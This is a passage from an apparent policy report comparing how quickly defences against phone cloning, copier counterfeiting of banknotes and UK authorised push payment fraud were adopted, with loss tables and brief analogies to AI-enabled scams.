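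The move to digital networks helped, because their standards included authentication and allowed conversations to be encrypted. But Dave Daniels, who ran fraud prevention at the carrier AirTouch, said in 1998 that most new digital carriers had not installed authentication, because it was difficult and expensive and they did not yet have a cloning problem. He expected them to have one when they sold phones that could also use the old analogue networks.

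### Who counted the losses

The estimates below cover all fraud against American mobile carriers, including cloning.

| Year | Estimated loss | Share of revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Over $100 million | | A federal appeals court |
| 1995 | About $800 million | 3.9% | Clarke and colleagues (dollars), CTIA (share) |
| 1996 | $650 million | | Secret Service, from the industry |
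| 1996 | $710 million | | House Judiciary Committee's *Wireless Telephone Protection Act* (1998), from the industry |
| 1996 | Over $800 million | 4% | CTIA, in 1999 |
| 1996 | $840 million | 4% | AirTouch |
| 1998 | About $150 million | Under 0.5% | CTIA, in 1999 |
| 1998 | $450 million | 1.5% | AirTouch |

The carriers produced nearly all of these figures, and the public bodies that quoted them did not check them independently. Losses peaked in 1995 or 1996 and then fell, but sources disagree on how much. CTIA later raised its estimate for 1996, which makes the subsequent fall look steeper. Its members had no common method for separating fraud from unpaid bills. Loss estimates were inconsistent even in court. Biderman and colleagues found that the Secret Service put the average loss per cloned phone at $1,606, while CTIA put it at $760.

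Estimates of losses from cloning alone vary even more. The trade magazine Urgent Communications put them at about $650 million a year, while a CTIA official quoted in RCR Wireless' *Fraud more difficult to detect as industry advances* put them at $300 million at most. CTIA said that technical fraud, which was mainly cloning, made up half of the 1998 total, or about $75 million. That is a fall of 75% from the lower estimate or 88% from the higher one. Cheaper airtime explains part of the fall, as a fraud consultant pointed out, because the same number of stolen calls would show up as a smaller loss. But airtime prices almost certainly did not fall by three-quarters in two years.

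### Why the losses fell

The Wireless Telephone Protection Act became law on 24 April 1998, too late to have started the fall in losses. Wheeler had told Congress seven months earlier that losses were already falling, and the House Judiciary Committee wrote in February 1998 that the industry expected lower losses for 1997, largely because of its own technology. Congress had outlawed cloning equipment in 1994, but prosecutors had to prove an intent to defraud. Sellers advertised copycat boxes for "educational purposes", and a Kentucky jury acquitted a man who openly sold cloned extension phones for $150. The 1998 act removed the need to prove intent for equipment that reprograms phones, though not for scanners, which have lawful uses. It set a maximum sentence of 15 years for a first offence.

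The law may have helped to eliminate the remaining cloning by making the equipment harder to buy, but prosecution was rare. Biderman and colleagues found 47 mobile phone cases in a random half of the federal sentences for access-device fraud, the offence that covers cloning, in fiscal year 1998. There were therefore probably about 94 federal cases that year, though state courts handled others.

Replacing old phones doesn't explain why fraud began to fall either, since 70% of phones still could not authenticate themselves at that point. The remaining explanation is the stopgaps, mainly fingerprinting and profiling, and the geography of the fraud supports it. The Secret Service told Congress that fraud was rising in smaller cities as carriers in larger ones installed expensive protection. One Midwestern carrier with 25 employees lost nearly $200,000 on ten stolen numbers. If cheaper airtime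 or tougher policing had caused the fall, small cities should have benefited too.

Demand for clones may also have weakened. Biderman and colleagues point out that by 2000 a criminal who wanted an untraceable phone could buy a cheap prepaid one. This probably matters more for the last years of the decade than for 1997.

### False subscriptions

Fraudsters who could no longer clone a customer's phone could instead open an account under a false or stolen name and never pay. A Drug Enforcement Administration witness told Congress in 1997 that this was a way round any technical fix. CTIA expected such subscription fraud to overtake cloning in 1999, and *Fraud finds new face in identification theft* (Gregson, 2001) describes fraud as shifting largely towards stolen identities.

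Yet Clarke and colleagues found little sign of displacement to other kinds of mobile phone fraud. CTIA's figures support this finding, because subscription fraud of about $75 million in 1998 was less than a tenth of the peak loss from all fraud. AirTouch's total leaves room for more displacement. If all fraud cost $450 million that year and cloning accounted for $75 million, other fraud cost $375 million, nearly half of the peak. Some of that fraud must have existed before, so $375 million is an upper limit on displacement. Carriers also recorded some subscription fraud as bad debt. A BellSouth fraud manager had heard that about a third of a carrier's bad debt was really undetected fraud, though she did not know whether this rule of thumb was right.

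So cloning nearly disappeared, and criminals replaced some of it with subscription fraud, but probably less than half.

### Why carriers moved fast

Carriers did not charge customers for cloned calls, so they had a direct reason to stop them. Some of the loss was revenue they might never have earned, but they also had to pay other phone companies for connections and long-distance calls. Because carriers ran the networks, they could install profiling software or fingerprinting equipment without asking customers to do anything. The equipment protected a carrier's own territory even if no other carrier bought any, whereas caller ID signing needs the carriers at both ends to take part.

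Authentication required new phones, but the industry had some control over those as well. CTIA ran a certification scheme that carriers relied on when choosing handsets, and it refused to certify any phone without authentication. Customers then got the defence when they bought their next phone.

The same incentive also limited how far carriers would reduce fraud. Small carriers had less to gain, and Daniels doubted that losses would fall much below 1% of revenue, because managers would lose interest. Progress was also slow in the early years. CTIA set up a fraud task force in 1990, but one of its officials later said that fraud was "not containable" in 1993 and 1994. Gregson (1997), in *D.C. Notes*, joked that the industry had taken seven years to discuss cloning openly.

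### The five dates

The table measures each lag from 1990, the year CTIA says cloning first became significant. An engineer who chaired the standards committee put the first cases in the late 1980s, and starting there would add a year or two to each lag. Nobody published a count of calls protected by fingerprinting, so the half-coverage row is based on authentication instead.

| Date | Event | Years since emergence |
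|---|---|---|
| Emergence | 1990: criminals clone phones in substantial numbers | 0 |
| Workable defence | 1994: publication of the authentication standard | 4 |
| Forcing date | None: no rule made carriers adopt a defence, and the 1998 law applied to criminals | None |
| Half coverage | Probably after November 1998 for authentication; exact date unknown | More than 8 |
| Measured effect | 1997: industry losses start to fall | 7 |

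Cloning losses fell after 7 years, the fastest of the American cases so far, compared with 14 years for chip cards and 17 or more for caller ID and email. Britain's chip cards took only 3 years, but that count starts late, and counterfeit losses there soon rose again. Cloning losses fell before the carriers' best defence had reached half of the phones in use.

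## Colour copiers and banknote security features

Unlike American phone companies, which learned about cloning from their losses, the US Treasury had a forecast of colour-copied banknotes several years before the copiers could do much harm. Security features that could defeat the copiers already existed by then.

Until the 1980s, forging a banknote well took skill and money. Genuine US notes have fine raised lines because they are printed by intaglio, which forces the paper into engraved plates. Most counterfeiters imitated these lines with photographic plates and an offset press. They had to print thousands of notes to recover their costs, and runs of that size usually gave the Secret Service, which polices counterfeiting, enough leads to find the press. Using a colour copier takes almost no skill, and somebody who copies five notes leaves very little to trace.

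### The 1985 forecast

In 1985 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported on the threat from new copiers and printers. *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (National Research Council, 1993) reprints its conclusions. The committee expected high-quality colour copiers, and scanners linked to printers, to become much more available within five years. It worried most about casual counterfeiters, such as an office worker who suddenly needs a few hundred dollars, stays late to copy some notes and tries one in a change machine. It thought such people would be too numerous and too irregular for the police to catch, and feared a serious loss of confidence in the currency.

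The committee recommended that the government start changing the notes at once so that the new features would be in place by the end of the decade. It wanted several features that worked in different ways, because a single advance in copying was unlikely to defeat them all. For the first redesign it chose a security thread, a watermark and fine dot patterns, all of which it called conventional technology. Colour-shifting ink and holograms needed more research. In 1987 another committee also urged the government to start at once.

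The forecast about the machines was roughly right. In 1985 two companies sold colour copiers, at more than $40,000 each. By 1992, according to the National Research Council's 1993 report, 21 companies made colour copiers and printers, and American offices had about 30,000 of the copiers. Counterfeit notes made on office copiers totalled $1 million in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. The Secret Service had seen only a few inkjet notes before October 1992, but in the next nine months it recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases, worth just over $66,000 in face value. These cases involved the kind of casual counterfeiter that the 1985 committee had described. In 23 of the 115 cases involving $20 notes, the counterfeiter passed a single note.

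### What the new notes contain

The Treasury added features in stages:

| Feature | First US notes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Security thread | Series 1990 | A thin plastic strip inside the paper shows the note's value when someone holds it up to the light, and glows under ultraviolet |
| Microprinting | Series 1990 | Letters 0.2 mm tall, in lines 0.05 mm wide, blur when a coarse machine copies them |
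| Watermark | 1996 | Variations in the thickness of the paper form a portrait that appears against the light |
| Colour-shifting ink | 1996 | The ink reflects different colours at different angles, such as green and black |
| Coloured background | 2003 | Subtle tints are hard to match with the four inks of an ordinary printer |
| 3-D ribbon | 2013 ($100 only) | Tiny lenses magnify the images beneath them, which seem to move as the note tilts |

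Microprinting had a short useful life. A printer with 300 dots per inch places its dots 0.085 mm apart, so a letter 0.2 mm tall is only about two dots high and prints as a smudge. At 600 dots per inch the letter is nearly five dots high, just enough to form a crude character. The council reported in 1993 that 600 dots per inch was becoming the standard. The thread and watermark don't have this weakness, because they need light from behind to be seen and a copier records light reflected from the surface.

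The redesigned $100 note of March 1996 was the first major change to the currency in nearly seventy years, and it introduced the watermark 11 years after the 1985 committee recommended it. According to the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006), officials expected to need a new design every seven to ten years. They met that schedule with the $20, which they redesigned again in 2003, but the next $100 took 17 years. The government unveiled it in April 2010 and planned to issue it in February 2011, but some sheets creased on the presses, leaving blank gaps in the printing, and the note did not come out until October 2013. Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, reported that the next new design was due to begin circulating in 2026.

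All these features depend on somebody checking them, and the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) found that the public apparently rarely checks. People have little reason to look, since anyone who finds a counterfeit must hand it over without compensation.

### How a copier recognises a banknote

Detection inside the copier avoids this problem because it stops the counterfeit from being made. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) showed that colour copiers detect five 1 mm circles in a fixed arrangement, which many countries print on their notes, usually in yellow.

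The copier scans the page in red, green and blue light. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so a banknote's small yellow circles, which the eye hardly notices, show up clearly in the blue image. The machine compares every part of that image with a template of the circle and marks the matches. If five of the marks have the right distances and angles between them, it refuses to copy the page. A small circle could appear on any document, but five in the right arrangement would hardly ever occur by chance. The check therefore rarely gets in the way of honest users, unlike a ban on unsigned calls.

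The American note designs issued from 2003 added one pattern for colour copiers to detect and another for digital equipment. By then, central banks had extended detection to home computers. Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) reports that Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, HP printer drivers and Canon scanner software contained code that blocked images of currency. Digimarc had apparently written the code for a group of 27 central banks, and the companies that used it did not know how it worked.

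Detection of this kind mainly stops people who don't try hard, as do the safeguards that AI developers build into their models. Murdoch (2006) found in *Software detection of banknote images* that some minor changes to a picture prevent recognition. A counterfeiter can also scan a note in pieces or use a machine without the detector, and in 2006 some combined printer-scanners still lacked one.

### Why old notes slow a redesign

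The United States has never recalled a banknote. A shopkeeper can't reject a 1988 note for having no watermark, so a counterfeiter can imitate the weakest design that people still accept. Chip cards had the same problem because they still carried a magnetic stripe.

Treasury figures on "supernotes", high-quality fake $100 notes that professionals print by the intaglio method, show that counterfeiters kept imitating the old design for years after the new one came out in 1996. Supernotes that imitated the old design exceeded those that imitated the 1996 design in value every year until 2003.

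Recalling the older notes would close the gap but might frighten people who hold dollars as savings, and nearly 60% of US currency was abroad in 2005. When the Series 1990 $100 note appeared in Russia, rumours spread that the United States would cancel the older ones, and the American ambassador had to deny the rumours on television. Instead of recalling old $100 notes, the Federal Reserve replaces them as banks return them, so notes that people keep at home are not replaced. It also did not destroy all the old $20 notes that came back.

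Treasury totals show that most $100 notes had the 1996 design by the end of 2004. The value of $100 notes rose from $241.5 billion at the end of 1995 to $516.7 billion at the end of 2004, so more than half would have had the new design even if no old note had left circulation. The same calculation shows that most $100 notes had a security thread by the end of 1999. These are the latest possible dates, since the Federal Reserve was withdrawing old notes throughout.

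### Did the forecast growth come?

The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reports that the share of counterfeit notes in the United States made with digital equipment rose from under 1% in 1995 to 54% in 2005. The 1995 figure is hard to reconcile with the $6 million to $8 million of copied notes in 1992, and may leave out older copiers. Among the counterfeiting operations that the Secret Service shut down, the digital share rose from 18.9% to 98%. The digital share of operations is higher than the digital share of notes because a person with an inkjet printer makes far fewer notes than a gang with a press.

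The growth in volume was much smaller. If copied notes had kept doubling every year, as they did from 1989 to 1992, they would have exceeded $1 billion by 2000. The table shows the value of counterfeit notes that Americans accepted, whatever the method used to make them. The last column divides this by the value of all US notes in circulation worldwide.

| Fiscal year | Counterfeits passed in the United States | Per $1 million in circulation |
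|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $17.1 million | About $60 |
| 2000 | $39.7 million | $70 |
| 2005 | $56.2 million | $74 |
| 2023 | $102.0 million | $44 |

Digital counterfeiting thus seems to have largely replaced offset printing without adding much to the total. Judson's best estimate is that about 1 in 80,000 notes in the United States is counterfeit, with an upper limit of 1 in 40,000. The official estimate from 2005 data was 1 in 10,000. Part of the difference comes from new evidence that a counterfeit usually lasts only about a month before somebody catches it.

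The committee's warning about enforcement proved more accurate. In 1991 the Secret Service seized about $5 in counterfeits before they reached circulation for every $1 that Americans accepted. In 2005 it seized less than $1, even counting seizures abroad. The ratio fell partly because the Secret Service had succeeded in closing large foreign operations, but also because small domestic ones are much harder to find before their notes circulate.

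### Prevention or overstatement

In 2006, the National Research Council wrote that the government's early action had produced "clear results" in the form of one of the lowest counterfeiting rates of any major currency. Controlled experiments cited in the 2007 report give this some support. People spotted counterfeits of the new designs more easily than those of the old ones, with the largest improvement for $100 notes. Canada's experience shows that the danger was real, since as many as 11% of merchants there stopped accepting the Canadian $100 note when counterfeits reached 300 per million notes of that denomination.

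The council's comparison between countries is weaker evidence. It puts the rate at 5 counterfeits per million notes for the dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The huge number of $1 notes, which hardly anyone forges, lowers the American figure, though the rate for $100 notes was still only 30 per million. Judson considers the first euro notes of 2002 generally more advanced than the 1996 dollar, yet counterfeiters copied them more often, so something other than security features must explain much of the difference.

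The fall in counterfeits that the Federal Reserve finds in bank deposits also overstates the real decline. For $100 notes, the rate dropped from 56.7 per million in 1996 to 7.6 in 2023, but over part of that period banks and shops began to catch more counterfeits before they reached the Federal Reserve. It found about 20% of all passed counterfeits in 2005 and only about 3% in 2023. The drop from $74 to $44 in the table is probably a more accurate measure.

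The case that officials overstated the threat rests on the early 1990s, when colour copiers were available and most notes had no new security features, yet copied notes were worth at most $8 million a year. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 1996 that Treasury and Secret Service officials took counterfeiting seriously but saw no economic threat to the monetary system. All the counterfeits detected in 1994 amounted to less than a thousandth of the currency in circulation.

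A likely reason is that copiers made counterfeits cheaper to produce but no easier to spend. The 205 inkjet cases of 1992 and 1993 averaged about $320 each. A counterfeiter has to hand over each note in person, and a shop that has lost money once will be more careful. Even in 2023, nearly 90% of the counterfeit notes of $20 or less were poor copies with little or no imitation of the security features. People still made such notes and some cashiers still accepted them, but the features probably helped banks remove them quickly.

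The committee was right about the machines and the new counterfeiters but probably overestimated how much counterfeit money they would pass. The redesigns helped keep the rate low, especially for $100 notes, but it is impossible to say by how much because there is no version of the same currency without them to compare.

### Why the Treasury could act in advance

The Treasury could put a security thread in the paper without the agreement of banks or shops. It approves the design, its own bureau prints the notes, and the Federal Reserve distributes them. Shops could accept the new notes without buying anything, although owners of vending machines had to update their sensors. Copier detection needed help only from the few firms that made copiers, and they adopted it voluntarily.

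The warning was also unusually specific, naming the machines, the likely offenders, a five-year period and the features to add. In Toner's terms, the Treasury had an adaptation buffer of about four years, from the 1985 report to the first sustained growth in copied notes. It used that time to prepare the thread and microprinting, but most of the redesign came later. Other industrial countries moved faster. By 1993 most of them had recently redesigned their notes, and 87.6% of Interpol's counterfeiting cases involved dollars, though the dollar's popularity abroad must explain some of that.

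### The five dates

The table measures each lag from 1989, when the number of copied notes began to double each year. The council's 2006 report puts the start of the fraud in the mid-1980s. Using that date would add about four years to each lag, and the workable defence would have arrived at about the same time as the fraud. Half coverage here means that half the notes carry the feature, whether or not anyone checks it.

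| Date | Event | Years since emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | 1989: counterfeits from office colour copiers begin to double each year | 0 |
| Workable defence | By 1985: the thread and watermark are already conventional technology | At least 4 before |
| Forcing date | None: the Treasury chose to redesign, and manufacturers adopted detection voluntarily | None |
| Half coverage, security thread | By the end of 1999, among $100 notes | 10 at most |
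| Half coverage, 1996 design | By the end of 2004, among $100 notes | 15 at most |
| Measured effect | 1998: the Federal Reserve starts to find fewer counterfeit $100 notes per million; no fall in digital counterfeits by 2005 | 9 for all counterfeit $100 notes; none for digital ones |

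## Payments that victims are tricked into making

A colour-copied banknote or a cloned phone contains something false that a machine can, in principle, detect. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the payment itself is genuine. A criminal persuades the account holder to send money, for example by posing as the bank's fraud team and warning that the customer's savings must move to a "safe account" at once. The customer logs in with the right password, enters the one-time code and approves the transfer. Every identity check passes because the right person is making the payment. ("Push" means that the payer tells the bank to send money. With a card, the shop's bank pulls it.)

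### From instant payments to a voluntary code

Britain has the best records of this fraud. In May 2008 its banks launched Faster Payments, and transfers that had taken up to three working days began to arrive within seconds. Victims no longer had time to change their minds, and criminals could move the money through several accounts before anybody reported the fraud. The online form asked for the payee's name, but banks routed the money by account number and sort code (which identifies the bank and branch) and did not check that the name matched the account.

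Fraudsters were tricking people into sending money long before 2008, so any start date for this fraud is partly arbitrary. The lags below start in May 2008, when anyone who controlled a bank account became able to move stolen money away quickly. Banks were also adding one-time codes to online banking at about that time, which probably made it easier to persuade an account's owner to empty it than to break into it.

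British law made banks refund payments that the customer had not authorised, but victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud had authorised theirs, so they usually bore the loss. In September 2016 the consumer group Which? made a "super-complaint", which a regulator must answer within 90 days, asking the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) to make banks bear more of the losses. The PSR decided that it lacked the evidence for this, but it got the banks to start counting cases. The losses they recorded for 2017, the first full year, came to £236 million.

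In May 2019 most of the large banks signed a voluntary code promising to refund customers who had taken reasonable care. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, and other firms refunded 17%. Losses were also almost four times lower on average for transactions under the code, though the firms that volunteered may already have had better controls.

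### How the name check works

The other early defence was Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer types with the name on the account. The PSR ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it by March 2020, then allowed them until the end of June because of the pandemic.

Suppose a homeowner owes £8,000 to a builder, Hill Roofing. A criminal who has broken into the builder's email sends her an invoice with new bank details.

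1. She types "Hill Roofing Ltd", the sort code and the account number, and says whether the account is personal or business.
2. Her bank sends these details to the bank that holds the account.
3. That bank compares the name with the one on the account, which is "D. Marsh".
4. It replies that the name matches, nearly matches or does not match, or that it cannot check. For a near match it also returns the correct name.
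5. Her bank shows her the reply, with a warning if there is no match, and she decides whether to pay.

The check warns the payer but does not block the payment, because many mismatches have innocent causes, such as a maiden name or a trading name.

Criminals can get round the check in several ways. They can tell the victim to expect the warning, perhaps by saying the new account is not on the system yet. They can open an account in a suitable name, for example by registering a company that sounds like the builder's. For years they could also use an account at a smaller firm that had not joined the scheme, so the check returned no answer. The PSR narrowed that gap by extending the scheme in October 2023 and October 2024.

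Other scams don't need a workaround. Someone who buys a non-existent motorbike from D. Marsh expects to pay D. Marsh, so the check returns a match and may reassure her. A victim who opens an account at a cryptocurrency exchange on the scammer's instructions also gets a match, because the account is in the victim's own name.

### Losses since 2020

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, separates the two situations. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay somebody genuine, but a criminal diverts the money. In "malicious payee" fraud, the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster. The table adds up the four scam types in each group. Its last row uses Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports the newest UK Finance figures.

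| Year | All APP losses | Cases | Redirected payments | Crooked payees | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421m | 154,614 | £220m | £200m | 42% |
| 2021 | £583m | 195,996 | £284m | £299m | 44% |
| 2022 | £485m | 207,372 | £241m | £245m | 59% |
| 2023 | £460m | 232,427 | £198m | £262m | 62% |
| 2024 | £484m | 231,474 | £160m | £324m | 56% |
| 2025 | £576m | 248,070 | £139m | £437m | 61% |
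| First half of 2026 | £316m | 138,345 | At most £90m | At least £226m | 65% |

Losses from redirected payments halved between 2021 and 2025, while losses to crooked payees rose by 46%. This is roughly what one would expect if the name check reduced redirected payments but had no effect on payments to crooked payees. The best evidence comes from invoice scams like the one on the homeowner, where losses fell by 18% in 2021, the first full year of the check, even though total APP losses rose by 39%.

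The check seems to have been less useful against criminals who pose as police or bank staff, probably because a caller can explain a warning away in a way that someone who emails a fake invoice can't. Losses from these scams rose by 51% in 2021 before falling 60% by 2025. UK Finance credits the fall to advertising campaigns and warnings during the payment.

### Who pays under the mandatory rule

Refunds became compulsory on 7 October 2024. The victim's bank must normally pay the refund within five business days, and it then recovers half from the firm that received the money. If the homeowner loses £8,000 and her bank deducts the optional excess of £100, she gets £7,900 and each bank pays £3,950. A bank must refund at most £85,000 per claim, so a victim who loses £100,000 may lose at least £15,000 of it for good.

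Unlike the chip-card liability shift, the refund rule makes both the sending and receiving firms pay, whatever defences they had. This was a large change for receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing even though they held the criminals' accounts.

A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was not cautious enough, for instance by ignoring a specific warning, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam hard to resist. Victims have 13 months to claim. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, and only payments within the UK through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the system for high-value transfers. It excludes:

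- international payments
- payments to cryptocurrency exchanges
- payments between a customer's own accounts, unless the criminal controlled the receiving one
- ordinary disputes with a seller
- payments for something unlawful

These exclusions explain why published refund rates differ so much. The PSR (2026) reports that victims recovered 88% of the money in reimbursable claims over the first 18 months, but only 301,500 of customers' 438,300 claims counted as reimbursable. Frontier Economics uses a better measure of how victims fared, dividing refunds by nearly all confirmed APP losses on Faster Payments, and finds that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

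### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics found that losses through Faster Payments were about 21% lower, or £73 million a year, in the year after the rule began than in April to December 2023, after allowing for a summer peak. Relative to all money sent through the system, losses fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million. Frontier dated each scam by the day the victim paid, and counted only losses reported within six months to compare recent months fairly with older ones.

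Yet UK Finance's total rose by 19% in 2025 and by another 22% in the first half of 2026. Much of the discrepancy comes from timing, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Many of the 2025 claims therefore concern payments made before the rule. Excluding investment scams, the total was £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025.

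The timing explanation is weaker for 2026, because by then more of the claims concerned payments made under the rule. Losses from scams other than investment scams were about £190 million in the first half of the year, a faster pace than in 2023 or 2025. The number of advance fee scams, in which the victim pays a fee or deposit for something that never arrives, more than doubled. Frontier's data stop in September 2025, so it could have missed a later rebound.

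The whole 21% is also hard to credit to the refund rule, since losses were falling before it began. Plenitude Consulting, summarising the PSR's data, puts them at £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier. Frontier treats the months from January 2024 as a transition period because banks already knew the final rule. That is plausible, but two other changes could also have reduced losses. The name check expanded at about the same time, and at the end of October 2024 a change in the law let banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer.

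The differences between firms are more persuasive. Before the rule, the highest rates of incoming fraud, relative to a firm's payments, were 25 to 40 times the lowest. After the rule made receiving firms liable, the five firms with the highest rates cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Chance is unlikely to explain such large falls at all five, although extreme rates do tend to become less extreme anyway. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier that the rule had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm then began to hold risky payments and monitor incoming ones more closely, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

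### Where the fraud went

Fraud grew in some types of payment that the rule does not cover. Victims sent £25.9 million abroad in 2023 and £69.6 million in 2025, and the number of such payments nearly quadrupled. Scam payments between accounts at the same bank rose from 1,646 to 17,959, though they totalled only £9.2 million. Which? criticised the lack of cover for both kinds of payment.

Frontier estimates that scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. These figures are rough because Frontier scaled them up from 13 firms that accounted for 56% of payments. The growth also began in spring 2023, before the PSR had settled the final rule, and the popularity of cryptocurrency must explain part of it.

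Fraudulent remote purchases with stolen card details rose from £360.5 million in 2023 to £423.5 million in 2025. UK Finance describes criminals tricking customers into reading out their one-time codes, much as they trick victims into making payments. The refund rule probably did not cause most of the increase, because the number of cases rose by a third in 2024, mostly before the rule took effect.

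Frontier's cost-benefit estimate depends heavily on how much of this is displacement. Subtracting new costs for payment firms of £44 million to £56 million a year from the £73 million fall in fraud gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The benefit grows by £18 million if scams that victims have not yet reported fell by as much as the others. Even with that addition, if the rule caused all of the £39 million rise in consumers' international losses, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the rule was worth its cost because fraud would probably have grown without it, which is a reasonable but untestable guess.

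### The banks' objections

The banks' main complaint is that they alone must pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. In UK Finance's data for 2025, 66% of cases started online and 17% by phone or text, and together these cases accounted for 60% of the money lost. The figures rely on victims' own accounts, but nobody seriously disputes that the scams start outside the banks. That is a good reason to charge platforms and phone companies as well, but not to charge the banks less, because they are the last firms able to stop the payment and one of them holds the criminal's account.

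British law has been slower to impose duties on the other firms. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to deal with fraudulent posts, but in November 2026 UK Finance was still pressing Ofcom, the communications regulator, for tougher duties. UK Finance also wants online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment, and technology and telecoms firms to help pay for prevention.

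Banks also feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless or tempt them to invent scams. They rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, and 0.5% by value because the customer was the fraudster. The true rates could be higher, because banks told Frontier that the caution standard was hard to apply, and a few banks suspected false claims that they could not prove. A January 2025 survey is more reassuring, since only 24% of consumers knew of the policy, and people are unlikely to take risks because of a guarantee they have never heard of. Customers could become less careful as awareness spreads.

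Total refunds across firms stayed about the same because a higher refund rate offset the fall in fraud, but at one firm they rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of revenue. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the PSR has seen no evidence of firms leaving the market. Shortly before the start date, after industry lobbying, the PSR cut the planned cap from £415,000 to £85,000. More than 99% of reimbursable claims are below the lower cap, so the change made little difference overall, though it matters a great deal to someone who loses a house deposit.

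### Rules in other countries

The Dutch bank Rabobank introduced a name check in 2017, three years before the large British banks, and other Dutch banks soon followed without being legally required to. Since 9 October 2025, eight years after Rabobank introduced its check, an EU regulation has required all banks in the euro area to offer a free one before every transfer in euros. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed that banks should refund customers when a criminal poses as their bank, and that a platform should repay the banks if it had ignored a report of the fraudulent content.

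Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, assigns losses in order. The bank bears the loss if it neglected a listed duty, such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter scam texts, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework covers phishing, in which criminals use stolen credentials to make the payment themselves, but not payments that victims knowingly make to fake investments or romance scammers, which account for much of the British total. For those, Singapore relies on a police power, in force since July 2025, to order banks to block transfers by people who refuse to believe they are being scammed.

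Australia has the broadest law. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, can cover banks, telecoms firms, social media, search advertising and messaging services. Once the government designates an industry, its firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, or face fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a firm that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund.

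Australia's reported scam losses had already fallen from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024, before the law existed. The government opened a national anti-scam centre in 2023 and the banks tightened their own checks, but the figures do not show which of these mattered. Losses can therefore fall without a British-style refund rule.

In the United States, federal law protects customers against unauthorised transfers, but banks generally treat a payment that the victim was tricked into making as authorised. No federal rule requires a name check or a refund. In 2023 Zelle, an instant payment network owned by large banks, began requiring its members to refund some victims of impostors. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Zelle's operator and three large banks for failing to protect customers, but it dropped the case in March 2025. A 2024 bill to widen banks'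 liability did not pass.

### The likeness to AI-enabled deception

Of the six cases, APP fraud is the closest to AI-enabled deception because the criminal targets a person's judgement. A cloned voice can make the lie more convincing, but the money still has to reach an account the criminal controls. The British defences act on the payment and the account, so nobody has to tell a real voice from a generated one. The homeowner would get the same "no match" reply if the false bank details came in a phone call that sounded exactly like her builder.

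The similarity is weaker where criminals use AI against account checks. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell anti-fraud software and wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report, describe deepfakes that help criminals pass identity checks when they open accounts. If that became cheap, criminals could open accounts in names that match the story they tell victims, and the name check would lose much of its value.

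AI could also change which scams are profitable. A romance scam involves 9.7 payments on average, and the criminal has to keep the conversation going from one payment to the next. Automated agents could do this with many victims at once. That would increase the kind of fraud that British defences have handled worst, where the payee's name gives the victim no warning. The vendors and Which? already attribute part of the recent growth in scams to AI, but neither says how many scams used it.

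Britain also had one regulator with authority over the firms at both ends of a payment. No single body has similar power over both the makers of AI tools and the channels scammers use to reach people.

### The five dates

Every lag would be eight years shorter if counted from the complaint that Which? made in 2016. For the name check, half coverage means that half of payments were at banks that offered it, including payments that customers made despite a warning.

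| Date | Event | Years since emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | May 2008: Britain launches instant payments | 0 |
| Workable defence | 2017: Rabobank introduces a name check in the Netherlands | 9 |
| Forcing date | 2020: deadline for the six largest British banking groups to check names | 12 |
| | October 2024: compulsory refunds, with the cost split between the two firms | 16 |
| Half coverage, name check | 2020: the largest groups, with about 90% of transactions, introduce it | 12 |
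| Half coverage, refunds | By 2022: the voluntary code covers about 90% of transactions | 14 at most |
| Measured effect | 2021: losses from invoice scams fall in the first full year of the name check | 13 |
| | From October 2024: domestic losses through Faster Payments are about 21% below 2023; no lasting fall in total APP losses by mid-2026 | 16 for domestic losses; none for the total |

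## What made some defences slow and others fast

The six cases contain eight rollouts, because France, Britain and the United States each introduced chip cards on their own schedule. The table lists them by the time they took to reach half coverage. Brackets give the lag in years from emergence, and "censored" means only a minimum lag is known. The British refund rule has no row because it moves the cost of a fraud but does not itself block one. The email row counts only policies of quarantine or reject, since a record whose policy is to do nothing stops no forgeries.

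| Rollout | Emergence | Workable defence | Forcing date | Half coverage | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards, UK | By about 2002 | 1994 (8 before) | 2005 (3) | 2004 to 2006 (2 to 4) | 2005 (3), with a relapse until 2008 |
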